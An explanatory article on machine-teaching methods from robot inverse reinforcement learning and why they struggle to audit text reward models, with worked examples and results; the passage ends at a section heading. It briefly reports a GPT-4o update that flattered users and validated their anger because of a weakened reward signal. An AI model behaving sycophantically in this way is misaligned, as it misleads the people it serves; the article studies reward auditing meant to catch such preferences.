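# Why feature-based example selection from robot teaching breaks down for text reward models

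## How examples are chosen to reveal a reward, for robots and for text

A reward function is a rule that assigns a numerical score to anything a machine might do. A robot that plans its own movements looks for the plan with the highest score, and chatbot developers train their language models to give answers that score well. Passengers and users usually see only the resulting behaviour, such as a car braking or a chatbot apologising. Robotics researchers have developed methods for choosing a few examples of behaviour from which a person can infer the rule. Developers of language models need similar methods, because the rule that scores their models' answers is usually a neural network with a vast number of internal settings, and nobody can tell from those settings what earns a high score.

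### A car with two weights

The robot methods begin with a *linear reward*, which is a weighted sum of features. A feature is a measurable property of a behaviour, such as how much time a manoeuvre loses or how close it brings the car to other cars. A feature's weight is the amount that each unit of the feature adds to the reward or subtracts from it. The list of all the weights is the *weight vector*.

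Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, gave a simulated car on a highway five features: closeness to another car, acceleration, departure from the starting speed, turning, and distance from the goal. They set the weight on closeness at −64 and the other four between −0.1 and −1, and described the resulting reward as not overly cautious about other cars. That would be hard for a stranger to guess from the weights, which is a good reason to show people behaviour instead.

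An example with two features shows how the inference works. Suppose a car has to move into the right lane, where another car is already driving. It can slow down and merge behind, which adds 4 units of delay, or speed up and merge ahead, which adds 2 units of closeness. Let D be the penalty per unit of delay and C the penalty per unit of closeness. The total penalty is 4D for merging behind and 2C for merging ahead, so a car that maximises its reward merges behind only if 4D is no larger than 2C. A passenger who sees it merge behind can conclude that the penalty per unit of closeness is at least twice the penalty per unit of delay. If the right lane had been empty, the passenger would have learned nothing about the penalties, because merging would have caused neither delay nor closeness and a car with any other penalties would have done the same.

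Now put the same car in heavier traffic, where falling in behind would cost 6 units of delay, and suppose that this time it cuts in ahead. Then 2C is no larger than 6D, so closeness weighs at most three times as much as delay. Two well-chosen merges have trapped the ratio between 2 and 3. (No number of merges will fix C and D separately. Doubling both leaves everything the car does unchanged.)

The passenger has been doing *inverse reinforcement learning*, which Ng and Russell (2000) defined in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They first described the set of all reward functions under which the observed behaviour would be optimal. An example teaches something only if it makes that set smaller.

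Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, built a selection method on this. If a robot takes one action when it could have taken another, the action it took must be at least as good. With a linear reward, that comparison becomes an inequality on the weights:

w · (μ_taken − μ_other) ≥ 0

Here w is the weight vector, and each μ lists how much of every feature the robot would go on to collect after that action. Each inequality slices the space of possible weight vectors in two and throws one side away. The true vector lies somewhere in the wedge that remains. To measure the size of the wedge, Cakmak and Lopes drew weight vectors at random from a box and counted how many satisfied all the inequalities so far. Their algorithm then added examples one at a time, always taking the one that left the fewest survivors. (Brown and Niekum, in *Machine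 Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), later recast the task as covering a list of inequalities with as few examples as possible.)

A single example can reveal a lot about a robot's reward. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a robot that delivers a package in ten steps, two of which are spent on a detour around mud. If each step has a penalty of 1, the reward for delivery must be at least 10, or the robot would have stayed put, and the penalty for entering the mud must be at least 2, or the robot would have driven straight through.

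### From elimination to degrees of belief

Striking out candidates altogether is a harsh way to reason. It presumes an observer who can tell a perfect manoeuvre from a nearly perfect one. Huang and colleagues therefore wrote the problem in Bayesian form, with elimination as a special case. The observer starts with a *prior*, a degree of belief in each candidate weight vector. Each candidate also has a *likelihood*, which expresses how probable the observed behaviour would be if that candidate were the true one. Belief after n examples is proportional to the product of the two:

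P(w | behaviours) ∝ P(w) × P(behaviour 1 | w) × … × P(behaviour n | w)

The selection method searches for situations in which the robot's best behaviour makes the observer's belief in the true weights as strong as possible. Under strict elimination, the likelihood of a behaviour is 1 if it is optimal for the candidate weights and 0 otherwise. A gentler likelihood is e^(−λg), where g is the gap between the observed behaviour and the optimal behaviour for the candidate weights, and λ sets how much a gap lowers the likelihood.

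In the merging-car example, suppose the delay penalty is fixed at 1 and the closeness penalty could be 1, 2.5 or 5, with equal belief in each. The true value is 2.5. After the merge into an empty lane, belief in 2.5 is still one third. After the merge behind, an eliminating observer rules out 1, and its belief in 2.5 rises to one half. After the merge ahead in heavy traffic, it rules out 5 and is certain of 2.5. An observer with the gentler likelihood, measuring the gap in lost reward with λ at 0.5, reaches only 0.42 after the merge behind and 0.67 after the merge ahead. It still gives both wrong candidates some probability, though less than at the start, so further examples would be worth showing.

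So the best examples depend on how the observer thinks, and any selection method has to assume how a person or program updates after seeing an example. This assumption is called the *learner model*. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, people predicted the car's driving better after examples chosen with one of the less strict models than after an example chosen for strict elimination.

### Teaching when the answer is already known

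Choosing examples to teach someone else is a different task from learning. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, illustrate this with a threshold between 0 and 1, where numbers below it get one label and numbers above it get the other. A learner who receives random labelled numbers needs on the order of 1,000 of them to locate the threshold to within 0.001. A learner who can choose which numbers to ask about needs about 10, since each answer halves the remaining interval. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples for any level of precision, one just below the threshold and one just above it.

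*Machine teaching* is the study of that last case, where the teacher has the answer and looks for the best examples to convey it. Zhu and colleagues describe a geologist who can sort rocks perfectly but can't put the skill directly into a student's head, and so has to choose which rocks to show. The teacher must balance how close the learner gets to the truth against the number of examples or the mental effort they require.

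The best example also depends on how the learner fits its data, even when the learner is a program that fits a straight line through the origin. Suppose the true slope is 2 and the only example is the point (1, 2), which lies on the line. Ordinary least squares recovers the slope of 2. Ridge regression, a common variant that adds a penalty to pull its estimates toward zero, returns a slope of 1 when the penalty's weight is 1, so an accurate and relevant example leaves it with the wrong slope. A teacher who knows this can show the point (1, 4), which is off the line, to get the ridge learner to a slope of 2.

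Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, introduced the *teaching dimension* to measure how few examples a teacher needs. For a single target, it is the smallest number of examples that leaves a given learner with only the correct answer, and for a whole family of possible answers, it is the number needed for the hardest one. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, illustrate this with the integers from 1 to 10 and a rule that labels every number below some threshold negative and the rest positive. The learner starts with all eleven possible thresholds, 1 to 11, and discards any that conflict with an example. To teach the threshold 9, the teacher shows that 8 is negative and 9 is positive. Two examples are the fewest that can rule out every other threshold.

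That result is fragile because it depends as much on the family of rivals as on the learner. Liu and Zhu point out that if the threshold can be any real number, the same discarding learner always has an interval of candidates left, so the teaching dimension becomes infinite, while a learner that picks the midpoint between the nearest opposite examples still needs only two. Goldman and Kearns describe a family in which one rule accepts every item and each rival rejects exactly one. Teaching the rule that accepts everything then takes an example of every item, because each example rules out only one rival. Showing by example that a reward has no odd exceptions is roughly the same problem.

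Some teachers construct examples freely, while others choose them from a *pool*, a finite set of existing items. Zhu and colleagues recommend a pool for many human learners because constructed examples may look like nonsense to them.

### Reward models for text

A *text reward model* is a language model trained to give a prompt and response a single score that stands for how much people would prefer the response. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual recipe. The training data consist of prompts with two responses each, one of which a human judge preferred. The model scores both, and the Bradley-Terry formula, an older model of paired comparisons, turns the difference into a probability:

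P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the judge's choice. If the preferred response scores 3 and the rejected one 1, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 2.13, and training would adjust the model to score the preferred response higher than the rejected one. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change none of them, and a score of 3 means nothing on its own.

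The network turns the text into a long list of numbers, the *hidden state*, and its last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. So in a narrow sense, a text reward model also has a linear reward. But these numbers have no names, and a reader can't work them out from the page the way a passenger can count car lengths. Lambert notes that reward modelling is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, since both infer a reward from evidence of what someone wants. A person who studies the finished reward model is making a second inference, about what the training produced.

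Developers then use the score to train another language model that will talk to users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that reward signals rate the model's answers to prompts, and updates make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Quirks in a reward signal can therefore become habits of a chatbot. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose training included an additional signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model flattered people and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding such behaviour in check. Standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, although some expert testers had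 said the model felt slightly off.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a growing fondness for goblins and gremlins in ChatGPT's metaphors to a reward that staff had designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. Staff compared outputs containing the creature words with outputs for the same task without them, and in 76.2% of the datasets they audited, this reward tended to score the creature versions higher. The comparison worked well, but staff already knew which words to look for because users and employees had been seeing goblins for months. Ideally, auditing a reward by examples would reveal such a preference before a chatbot learns it.

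The scores alone will not do that. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RewardExplainer* that comparing scores shows which response the model ranks higher, but not which property of the response made the difference. An auditor can, however, show a reader *comparison pairs*, each with two responses to the same prompt and the model's scores or preference. If the reward were linear in features the reader knew, each pair would yield an inequality of the same form as the car's merge did. The reader would not need to write down any weights. Huang and colleagues asked only that passengers be able to anticipate the car's behavior in new situations, and the equivalent test here is whether the reader can predict which of two unseen responses will score higher.

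### Three assumptions

The robot methods rest on three assumptions, all of which come easily in a simulator.

One assumption is that teacher and learner share a known set of features. Huang and colleagues assumed that people already knew which features were relevant to the car, and left the question of how to establish that shared knowledge for later. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* likewise assumes that the person knows everything about the task except the weights. Huang and colleagues add that a linear reward involves no loss of generality, since features can be arbitrarily complex. That is correct, but the person must then already know those complex features. Any reward is linear in one feature if that feature is the reward itself, and a person who already knew that feature would have nothing left to learn.

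The methods also need a set of behaviours that a computer can search. Huang and colleagues had 21,216 traffic situations and could compute the car's best trajectory in any of them under any candidate weights. The delivery robot had 25,600 possible demonstrations. A text reward model can score any string of words, so an auditor cannot search every possible response. The auditor has to either choose from a pool of existing responses, which may not contain the revealing pair, or write new ones, which may differ in unintended ways.

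Finally, the person has to follow all the features at once. An eliminating observer checks each behaviour against every alternative, under every candidate weight vector. Even with only three features in the delivery robot's reward, the researchers expected people to need easier examples first and less clutter on the screen. Two chatbot answers can differ in length, tone, accuracy, layout and confidence at once, and a reader who tracks only two of these is likely to credit the whole difference in score to one of them.

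## Mathematical results when teacher and learner share the features

The first assumption of the robot methods is that teacher and learner describe behaviour with the same features and the learner lacks only the weights. Under this assumption, the number of examples the learner needs varies widely. It may need only one, even with thousands of features, if it starts from a suitable default guess. A learner that fits its data without any default needs at least as many examples as there are features. The number also depends heavily on whether the teacher can construct examples or has to choose them from a pool.

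### Shrinking the volume of candidates

Cakmak and Lopes's algorithm estimates the volume of the remaining wedge by random sampling and always adds the example that shrinks it most. Such a *greedy* algorithm never revises earlier choices, so it can miss a better combination. An example never rules out more weight vectors late in the sequence than it would have at the start, since earlier examples may have removed some of the same ones. When returns diminish in this way, a general theorem guarantees that the greedy set removes at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the volume that the best set of the same size would remove.

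Cakmak and Lopes tried the algorithm on two maps with three features each. In one task, the robot could reach its goal by a short road over heavily penalized ground or a long road over lightly penalized ground. The algorithm needed only one demonstration, which started near the point where the two roads were equally good. A choice between nearly equal roads reveals almost exactly how the task weighs distance against rough ground, while taking the long road when the short one is far worse reveals very little. Learners who saw demonstrations from random starting points needed about 16 times as many on the first map and 8 times as many on the second to do similarly well.

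People seldom find such demonstrations without help. Cakmak and Lopes asked 40 participants to pick the most informative demonstrations, and 5 picked an optimal set. They gave another 40 a tip to look for places where the alternatives were also good options, and 17 of them succeeded. An auditor applying this tip to text would look for two responses with very different features but almost the same score.

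However, the volume of the surviving set of weight vectors is a poor stopping criterion. Brown and Niekum, in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the algorithm stops when the volume falls below some threshold, but the teacher can't tell from any fixed threshold how badly the learner would still act. Ties also cause a failure. If two actions are equally good and the teacher demonstrates both, the learner gets the same inequality in both directions, which makes it an equation. The surviving weight vectors then form a flat slice with no volume, so the algorithm reports zero uncertainty and stops, although the slice may still contain a huge range of candidates.

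Random sampling also breaks down as the number of features grows. Suppose a set of examples determines only whether each weight is positive or negative. With 8 features, one random weight vector in 256 matches the examples. With 20, about one in a million does, so an algorithm that draws a million vectors can expect only one match, which is too few to determine whether another example would help. Fewer vectors match if the examples also constrain the ratios between the weights.

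### Covering the inequalities instead

Brown and Niekum's replacement, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), does without volumes. It rests on the observation that a learner who knows every inequality implied by the robot's optimal behaviour knows enough to behave equally well. Any weight vector that satisfies them all will do, apart from degenerate ones that reward everything equally. The algorithm has five steps:

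1. Compute the robot's optimal behaviour under the true weights, and the feature totals that would follow from each action in each situation.
2. Write down an inequality for every optimal action and every alternative to it.
3. Discard the inequalities that the others already imply.
4. Generate a demonstration from each starting situation, and note which of the remaining inequalities it supplies.
5. Take the demonstration that supplies the most inequalities still missing, and repeat until none is missing.

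The third step removes inequalities that the others already imply. For the merging car, once one merge has shown that closeness weighs at least twice as much as delay, another showing that it weighs at least one and a half times as much adds no information. A computer finds redundant inequalities by dropping one at a time and using linear programming to check whether the rest still imply it.

Brown and Niekum work through a grid of two rows and three columns. The goal is the top left cell, the cell beside it is grey, and all the others are white. From the top right corner, a robot can go straight through the grey cell or around it along the bottom row. Each step's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Let W be the reward for a white cell and G the reward for the grey one. The straight route collects W + 0.9G + 0.81W, and the detour collects W + 0.9W + 0.81W + 0.729W + 0.6561W.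 If the robot takes the detour, the second sum must be at least as large as the first, and this simplifies to

2.539W ≥ G

Both rewards are negative, so the penalty for entering the grey cell must be at least 2.539 times the penalty for entering a white one. The only other inequality left after the third step is that W can't be positive, since the robot would otherwise put off reaching the goal. A single demonstration from the top right corner provides both inequalities. For contrast, Brown and Niekum show a less informative demonstration, which reveals only that neither colour is worth seeking out and that grey is no better than white.

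Brown and Niekum then compared the methods on 20 random grid worlds, each with 81 cells and 8 features. Each example paired one situation with the action taken there. A standard learner inferred weights from the chosen examples. They measured the learner's *policy loss*, the reward under the true weights that it would lose by acting on the inferred ones.

| Method | Examples chosen | Policy loss | Wrong actions | Time |
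|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOT | 17.16 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.97 seconds |
| SCOT without the third step | 66.74 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12 seconds |
| Volume method, 100,000 samples | 5.15 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 seconds |
| Volume method, 10 million samples | 8.45 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 seconds |
| Random choice | 17.70 | 0.015 | 10.1% | about 0 seconds |

The volume method took nearly three hours and chose only half as many examples as SCOT. Random choice, with about as many examples as SCOT, had a small policy loss, far below the volume method's, which means that much of the volume method's poor result came from stopping too early. SCOT's careful selection did reduce the share of wrong actions, which was 0.7% against 10.1% for random choice.

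Ties might have explained the early stopping, so Brown and Niekum ran another test in which the robot always took the same action in the same situation. They used a smaller grid, varied the number of features, and ran the volume method with a million samples. With 10 or more features, the method consistently chose too few demonstrations. The number it chose fell slightly as they added features, while the number SCOT chose kept rising.

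SCOT's greedy last step is still an approximation. In *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*, Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2023) solve a closely related problem exactly, for a learner that copies the teacher's choices and a teacher who picks situations from a finite pool. One of their examples is a game with six slots, in which the player must take the diamond with the most edges, or the rightmost one if several tie. If the learner's features are the slot number and the number of edges, two of the 15,624 possible boards are enough to teach the whole rule.

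They also proved that finding the smallest set is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. The greedy shortcut usually finds a set close to the smallest size. Brown and Niekum gave SCOT the same 63% guarantee as the volume method, but that figure describes the share of inequalities that a fixed number of greedy picks will cover. Bharti and colleagues give a bound on the number of picks needed to cover all of them, which grows with the logarithm of the number of rejected alternatives in each situation.

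A small number of features does not guarantee a small set of examples, either. Bharti and colleagues built a family of problems with three features and numbered situations, in which the teacher must show every situation whose number does not divide another situation's number. When the numbers run from 2 to 44, the teacher must show 22 of the 43 situations. For an eliminating learner, the size of the set depends on how many sides the wedge of surviving weight vectors has, and even in three dimensions it can have any number.

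### One made-to-order example

Liu and Zhu studied learners that settle on a single weight vector instead of keeping every candidate. Their simplest result concerns ridge regression, the line-fitting method with a pull toward zero. For one example with features x and label y, the learner picks the weight vector θ that minimises

½(x · θ − y)² + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖² is the squared length of the vector, the sum of its squared weights, and λ is the regularisation constant, which sets the strength of the pull. At the minimum, the slope is zero in every direction:

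(x · θ − y)x + λθ = 0

To convey a target weight vector θ*, the teacher makes an example with features x = θ* and label y = ‖θ*‖² + λ. Substituting θ = θ* into the equation gives (‖θ*‖² − ‖θ*‖² − λ)θ* + λθ*, which is zero. The learner minimises a convex function with only one minimum, so it must land exactly on the target. The argument holds for any number of features.

If the target weights are (3, 4) and λ = 1, the teacher can produce them exactly with one example that has features (3, 4) and label 26. The learner's answer is some multiple c of (3, 4), because a component perpendicular to the example would add to the penalty without improving the fit. Minimising ½(25c − 26)² + ½ · 25c² gives c = 1. The true reward of this example is 25, so the teacher overstates it by 1, which exactly offsets the penalty's pull toward zero. A label of 25 would have given c of about 0.96. All the weights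 would then be about 4% too small but in the right proportions, so the learner would still rank any two behaviours correctly.

Teaching with one example works because the example gives no information about directions orthogonal to it, so regularization sets the learner's weights to zero in those directions. The target weights are also zero there because the teacher chose an example parallel to the target.

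Learning from comparisons works in much the same way. The Bradley-Terry formula is logistic regression applied to the difference between two responses. Liu and Zhu show that one example is enough to teach the correct ranking to a logistic learner with the same pull toward zero and no constant term. Teaching it the exact weights takes λ‖θ*‖²/0.2785 examples, rounded up, which is 90 for the weights (3, 4) when λ = 1. Their construction repeats the same example 90 times. Again, neither count depends on the number of features.

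Without a regulariser, if there are d features and fewer than d examples, at least one direction in weight space is orthogonal to every example. The learner can move its weights in that direction without changing its predictions on those examples, so it has no basis for choosing the target over other weights that fit them equally well. Liu and Zhu's general bound counts the directions that the regulariser leaves free, and it rises to d examples when there is no regulariser.

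An eliminating learner gains most from near-ties, while a ridge learner needs an example that points in the same direction as the weights and so has the highest possible score for its size. A teacher who mistakes one learner for the other can easily pick examples from the wrong end of the score range.

### The linear last layer

All of this applies, formally, to text reward models, since their last layer is linear. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, write the score as

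score = w · h

Here w is the weight vector and h is the hidden state for the prompt and response together, so the numbers in h serve as the features. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that h contains 4,096 numbers in Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a text reward model with 8 billion parameters.

If a learner can see hidden states and scores, each response supplies one equation in 4,096 unknown weights. With only two weights, for example, a response with hidden state (1, 2) and score 8 gives w₁ + 2w₂ = 8, another with hidden state (3, 1) and score 9 gives 3w₁ + w₂ = 9, and the only solution is w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3. In general, d responses determine d weights if the hidden states are linearly independent, meaning that none is a sum of multiples of the others. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) proved the same in *Value Alignment Verification* for robots whose rewards a tester can query directly.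 If the scores are noisy, they suggest fitting the weights by linear regression, which takes more examples. Noise is likely here because Nadaf ran the Skywork model in a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits.

Some reward models, such as those in *CRISP* (2026), add a constant to every score. The constant is one more unknown, so the learner needs one more response to determine it. The constant cancels when the learner subtracts one score from another, so it does not affect comparison pairs.

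Other designs depart further from the linear formula. *BaseReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for text and images, found that a single linear layer at the end gave the worst results of the designs tried, and adopted two layers with a non-linear step between them. The theory can still be applied to the numbers that enter the last layer. It is harder to apply to *ArmoRM*, which Nadaf also examined. *ArmoRM* scores 19 objectives and mixes them in proportions that depend on the prompt, so no single weight vector describes it.

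A program has little need to recover the weights from examples, because anyone who has downloaded an open reward model can read all 4,096 weights from the file. The examples are for a person, who would have to read 4,096 responses. At 200 words each, that would take more than 50 hours at an ordinary pace, and the person would not see any of the hidden states in the text.

The score is also linear only at the last layer. Each part of the network adds something to the hidden state, so linear algebra can divide a score exactly among the parts. Nadaf found that the parts with large shares were not the ones that mattered most when he swapped their outputs between a preferred and a rejected response. The average rank correlation between share and effect, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, was −0.256 in the Skywork model and −0.027 in *ArmoRM*. An exact division of the score can therefore be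 a poor guide to what would happen if something changed before the last layer.

### Choosing from a pool of texts

The one-example result requires a response whose hidden state points along the weight vector. The hidden state's length doesn't matter, since any multiple of the target works if the label is adjusted to match. But nobody knows how to write a text that produces a chosen hidden state, because the writer controls only the words, and many non-linear layers turn these into the hidden state's 4,096 numbers. Liu and Zhu let their teacher construct any input and explicitly did not consider teaching from a fixed pool. An auditor has to search existing responses for one whose hidden state points in roughly the right direction.

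After one comparison pair, a ridge learner's weights point along the difference between the pair's two hidden states. If such differences were spread evenly in all directions, a learner whose weights were 60 degrees from the target weights would order two thirds of new pairs correctly, and one at 90 degrees would do no better than chance. In 4,096 dimensions, almost any two random directions are close to 90 degrees apart. Even the best of a million random pairs would leave the learner about 85 degrees off, and it would order about 52% of new pairs correctly.

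In real reward models, pairs with the same kind of flaw appear to share directions in hidden state. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a flawed one. For each of eight reward models, they took the three or four kinds of flaw that most often led the model to score the flawed response higher, such as fake authority and missing caveats. Using a training set of about 160 pairs, they averaged the differences in hidden state for each kind over the pairs the model had scored wrongly, then removed the resulting directions from the model's weight vector. On new pairs with the same kinds of flaw, the share in which the good response scored higher rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points. This would be unlikely if the difference for each pair pointed in an unrelated direction. A few dozen pairs can evidently reveal directions that matter for other pairs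 of the same kind, though each direction covers one kind of flaw and not the whole reward.

SCOT does badly on a small pool because there may be no redundant pairs to remove. Each comparison pair supplies one inequality, which is redundant only if the pair's difference in hidden states is a sum of positive multiples of the other pairs' differences. That never happens when the differences are linearly independent. If the differences for all 1,203 pairs from Liu and colleagues' benchmark were independent, which is possible with a 4,096-number hidden state, SCOT would return every pair.

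A larger pool would contain redundant pairs, but the set would still have a minimum size. Closing off a wedge takes at least two sides in a plane, three in ordinary space, and in general as many as there are dimensions. So if the differences in the pool span all 4,096 dimensions, an eliminating learner needs at least 4,096 pairs before it knows every preference in the pool. An auditor who accepts some mistakes would need fewer, and how many fewer depends on how tightly real hidden states cluster.

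### What text makes easier

In one respect the auditor of a text reward model is better off than the robot's teacher. SCOT has to work out the robot's optimal behaviour before it can write down any inequality, and the inequalities hold only if the robot really does behave optimally. With text there is nothing to plan. The auditor runs the reward model on two responses, and whichever scores higher, the result is a valid constraint on the weights. Neither response has to be any good. If the auditor also shows the scores, the learner gets an equation instead of an inequality:

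w · (h_A − h_B) = score of A − score of B

An auditor who relies on comparisons gets less information from each example than a demonstration would provide. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of feedback for teaching a linear reward. With a budget of five examples, demonstrations narrowed the possible weights most, because each one compares the chosen action with all its alternatives, whereas a comparison yields a single inequality. With unlimited examples, comparisons narrowed the weights most, because they can cover any two behaviours, while a demonstration only compares the best behaviour with others. A human reader can get through only a few examples, so the small-budget result is the relevant one. The auditor could recover some of the lost information by ranking ten responses to the same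 prompt. The nine comparisons between neighbours in the ranking imply the order of all 45 possible pairs, though the reader then has to read ten responses.

Larian and colleagues also proved that examples from a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous, no matter how many are given. Their algorithm, a successor to SCOT, therefore picks environments that complement one another, then picks examples within them. Learners taught this way lost less reward in new environments than learners taught with the same budget spread evenly. The equivalent for text would be to choose prompts first, then responses.

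Checking a reward can take far fewer examples than teaching one. Brown and colleagues designed tests for a person who already knows what the reward should be and wants to check whether a robot's reward leads to the same behaviour. In one small world, the robot should reach a green square (worth 50) without wasting steps (−1 each) or entering water (−50). Two questions, each asking which of two paths the robot prefers, are enough to verify any robot that shares the features and acts rationally on a linear reward. In a driving simulator, where the researchers supplied the hidden reward to check against, one test achieved perfect accuracy with six questions.

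Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the teacher and learner share linear features. To meet it for the Skywork model, a tester would have to know 4,096 unnamed feature values for every response.

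## Mathematical results when the learner lacks the teacher's features

Huang and colleagues note that a linear formula can represent any reward if its features are complex enough. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum likewise call the assumption of a linear reward "not restrictive", because features can be nonlinear functions of the robot's situation. Neither point shows that the reward can be taught to someone who lacks those features.

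Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for a bulleted list in a long answer, subtracts 1 point for a list in a short answer, and gives no points for length alone. No weights on the two features "has a list" and "is long" can produce these scores. Adding a third feature, "is long and has a list", makes the reward linear in the features, with weights of −1, 0 and 2 respectively.

Two comparison pairs can rule out every candidate for an eliminating reader who has only the first two features. In one pair, both answers are long and the one with the list wins, so the weight on lists must be positive. In the other, both are short and the one with the list loses, so the weight must be negative. A reader who instead fits the scores by least squares, after seeing one answer of each of the four kinds, wrongly concludes both that lists don't matter and that long answers earn an extra point.

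Making the features more complex therefore only moves the difficulty from the formula to the learner, who must already know those features. Later methods still assume this knowledge. In *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (2023), the teacher adapts to the learner's progress, but both observe the same numerical features of every situation. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) argues that nobody can realistically specify in advance every feature that matters to a person, so a robot's features will usually differ from a human's.

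### Five cells in a row

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) analyzes what happens when the learner's features differ from the teacher's. In its model, the true reward is linear in features that the teacher knows. The teacher sees a vector of feature values φ, and the learner sees Aφ, where the matrix A is the learner's *worldview*. If a reward depends on accuracy, tone and formatting, a reader who notices only accuracy has the worldview (1 0 0). A worldview can also blend features, so a reader with the rows (1 0 0) and (0 1 1) judges accuracy separately but takes in tone and formatting together, as a general impression of polish.

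The learner watches demonstrations and then looks for behaviour that produces the same totals for the features it can see. Haug and colleagues show how this goes wrong using a row of five cells, worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 per visit. A robot moves one cell left or right at every step. Its best plan is to head right and then alternate between the last two cells, where it earns an average of 0.75 per step.

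The learner can see only whether the robot is in the middle cell. Averaged over all starting cells, the best plan and its mirror image visit the middle equally often. The mirror image heads left and then moves back and forth between the two worst cells, for a reward of −0.75 per step. The learner may therefore adopt either plan, and the teacher cannot control which.

The teacher can improve the worst outcome by demonstrating a suboptimal plan. Suppose its robot goes to the middle cell, then moves back and forth between that cell and the one to its right, earning 0.25 per step. The only other fixed plan that looks the same to the learner moves between the middle cell and the one to its left, and earns −0.25 per step. SCOT and the other selection methods never demonstrate suboptimal behaviour.

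### Teaching risk

To measure how much a learner could lose in this way, Haug and colleagues define the *teaching risk*:

ρ(A; w) = the largest value of w · v, over all v with Av = 0 and a length of at most 1

Here w is the true weight vector, scaled to length 1, and v is any feature difference the learner can't see. The result is the length of w's component in those unseen directions. It ranges from 0, when the learner sees everything that affects the reward, to 1, when it sees none of it.

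Suppose a reward model has weights of 0.8 on accuracy, 0.48 on confident tone and 0.36 on list formatting. The squares of these weights add up to 1, so the weight vector has length 1. For a reader who notices only accuracy, the risk is √(0.48² + 0.36²) = 0.6. Telling this reader to watch the tone lowers the risk to 0.36, because only formatting remains hidden. Pointing out formatting instead leaves tone hidden and lowers the risk only to 0.48.

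This number is the largest possible score gap between two answers that are one unit apart in feature space but look equal to the reader. For example, suppose two answers are equally accurate, but one is ahead by 0.8 on tone and 0.6 on formatting. They are one unit apart, and their scores differ by 0.8 × 0.48 + 0.6 × 0.36 = 0.6.

Merging two features can do much less harm than not seeing them at all. A reader who lumps tone and formatting together as polish misses only changes in which a gain in one offsets a loss in the other. Because the two weights are similar, these changes barely affect the score, and the reader's risk is only 0.08. But if the reward model penalised lists, with a weight of −0.36, the same reader's risk would be 0.59, almost as high as that of a reader who notices only accuracy.

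Haug and colleagues then bound the harm. If the learner matches the teacher's totals to within ε in the features it can see, the gap between them in true reward is less than

ε/σ + ρ × D

D is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two behaviours. σ is the smallest factor by which the worldview scales a direction that the learner does see. For example, a reader who perceives differences in accuracy at half their true size has a σ of 0.5, so mismatches count double. With more demonstrations, the learner can reduce ε but not the second term. If ρ is 0.6 and D is 10, the guarantee never gets better than 6, however many examples the teacher shows.

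### When the best behaviour looks like a mistake

A missing feature can also make optimal demonstrations look suboptimal to the learner. Haug and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a teaching risk above zero makes truly optimal behaviour suboptimal under every reward the learner can express, except a reward of zero for everything.

Suppose behaviour has two features and the achievable feature totals form a disc of radius 1. If the true weights are 0.8 and 0.6, the best point on the disc is (0.8, 0.6). A learner who sees only the first feature would expect the robot to reach 1 if that feature's weight is positive and −1 if it is negative. The robot's actual total of 0.8 looks like a mistake in both cases, so a learner that rules out rewards inconsistent with the robot's behaviour would rule out every candidate.

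The proof requires the achievable totals to fill a region with an interior and a smooth boundary, like the disc. If they fill a square instead, with both features running from −1 to 1, the best point is the corner (1, 1). That corner also has the highest possible value of the first feature, so the learner sees behavior that would be equally optimal for a robot that values only that feature. The smoothness condition rules out every task with finitely many situations and actions, including every grid world, because the region then has flat faces and corners. For those tasks, the result is at best an approximation.

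A finite pool of responses also has corners, so the top-scoring response may make perfect sense to a reader who has missed half the reasons for its score. This is worse for an auditor than an inexplicable result, which would at least show that something was missing.

In the other direction, Haug and colleagues proved that some reward the learner can express makes the truly best behaviour nearly optimal, with a shortfall of at most D × ‖A‖ × ρ/√(1 − ρ²), where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which the worldview stretches any direction. The factor ρ/√(1 − ρ²) is 0.75 when the risk ρ is 0.6 and 0.39 when ρ is 0.36. The bound is loose. For the disc, it allows a shortfall of 1.5, but the actual shortfall is 0.2.

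### Features first, then demonstrations

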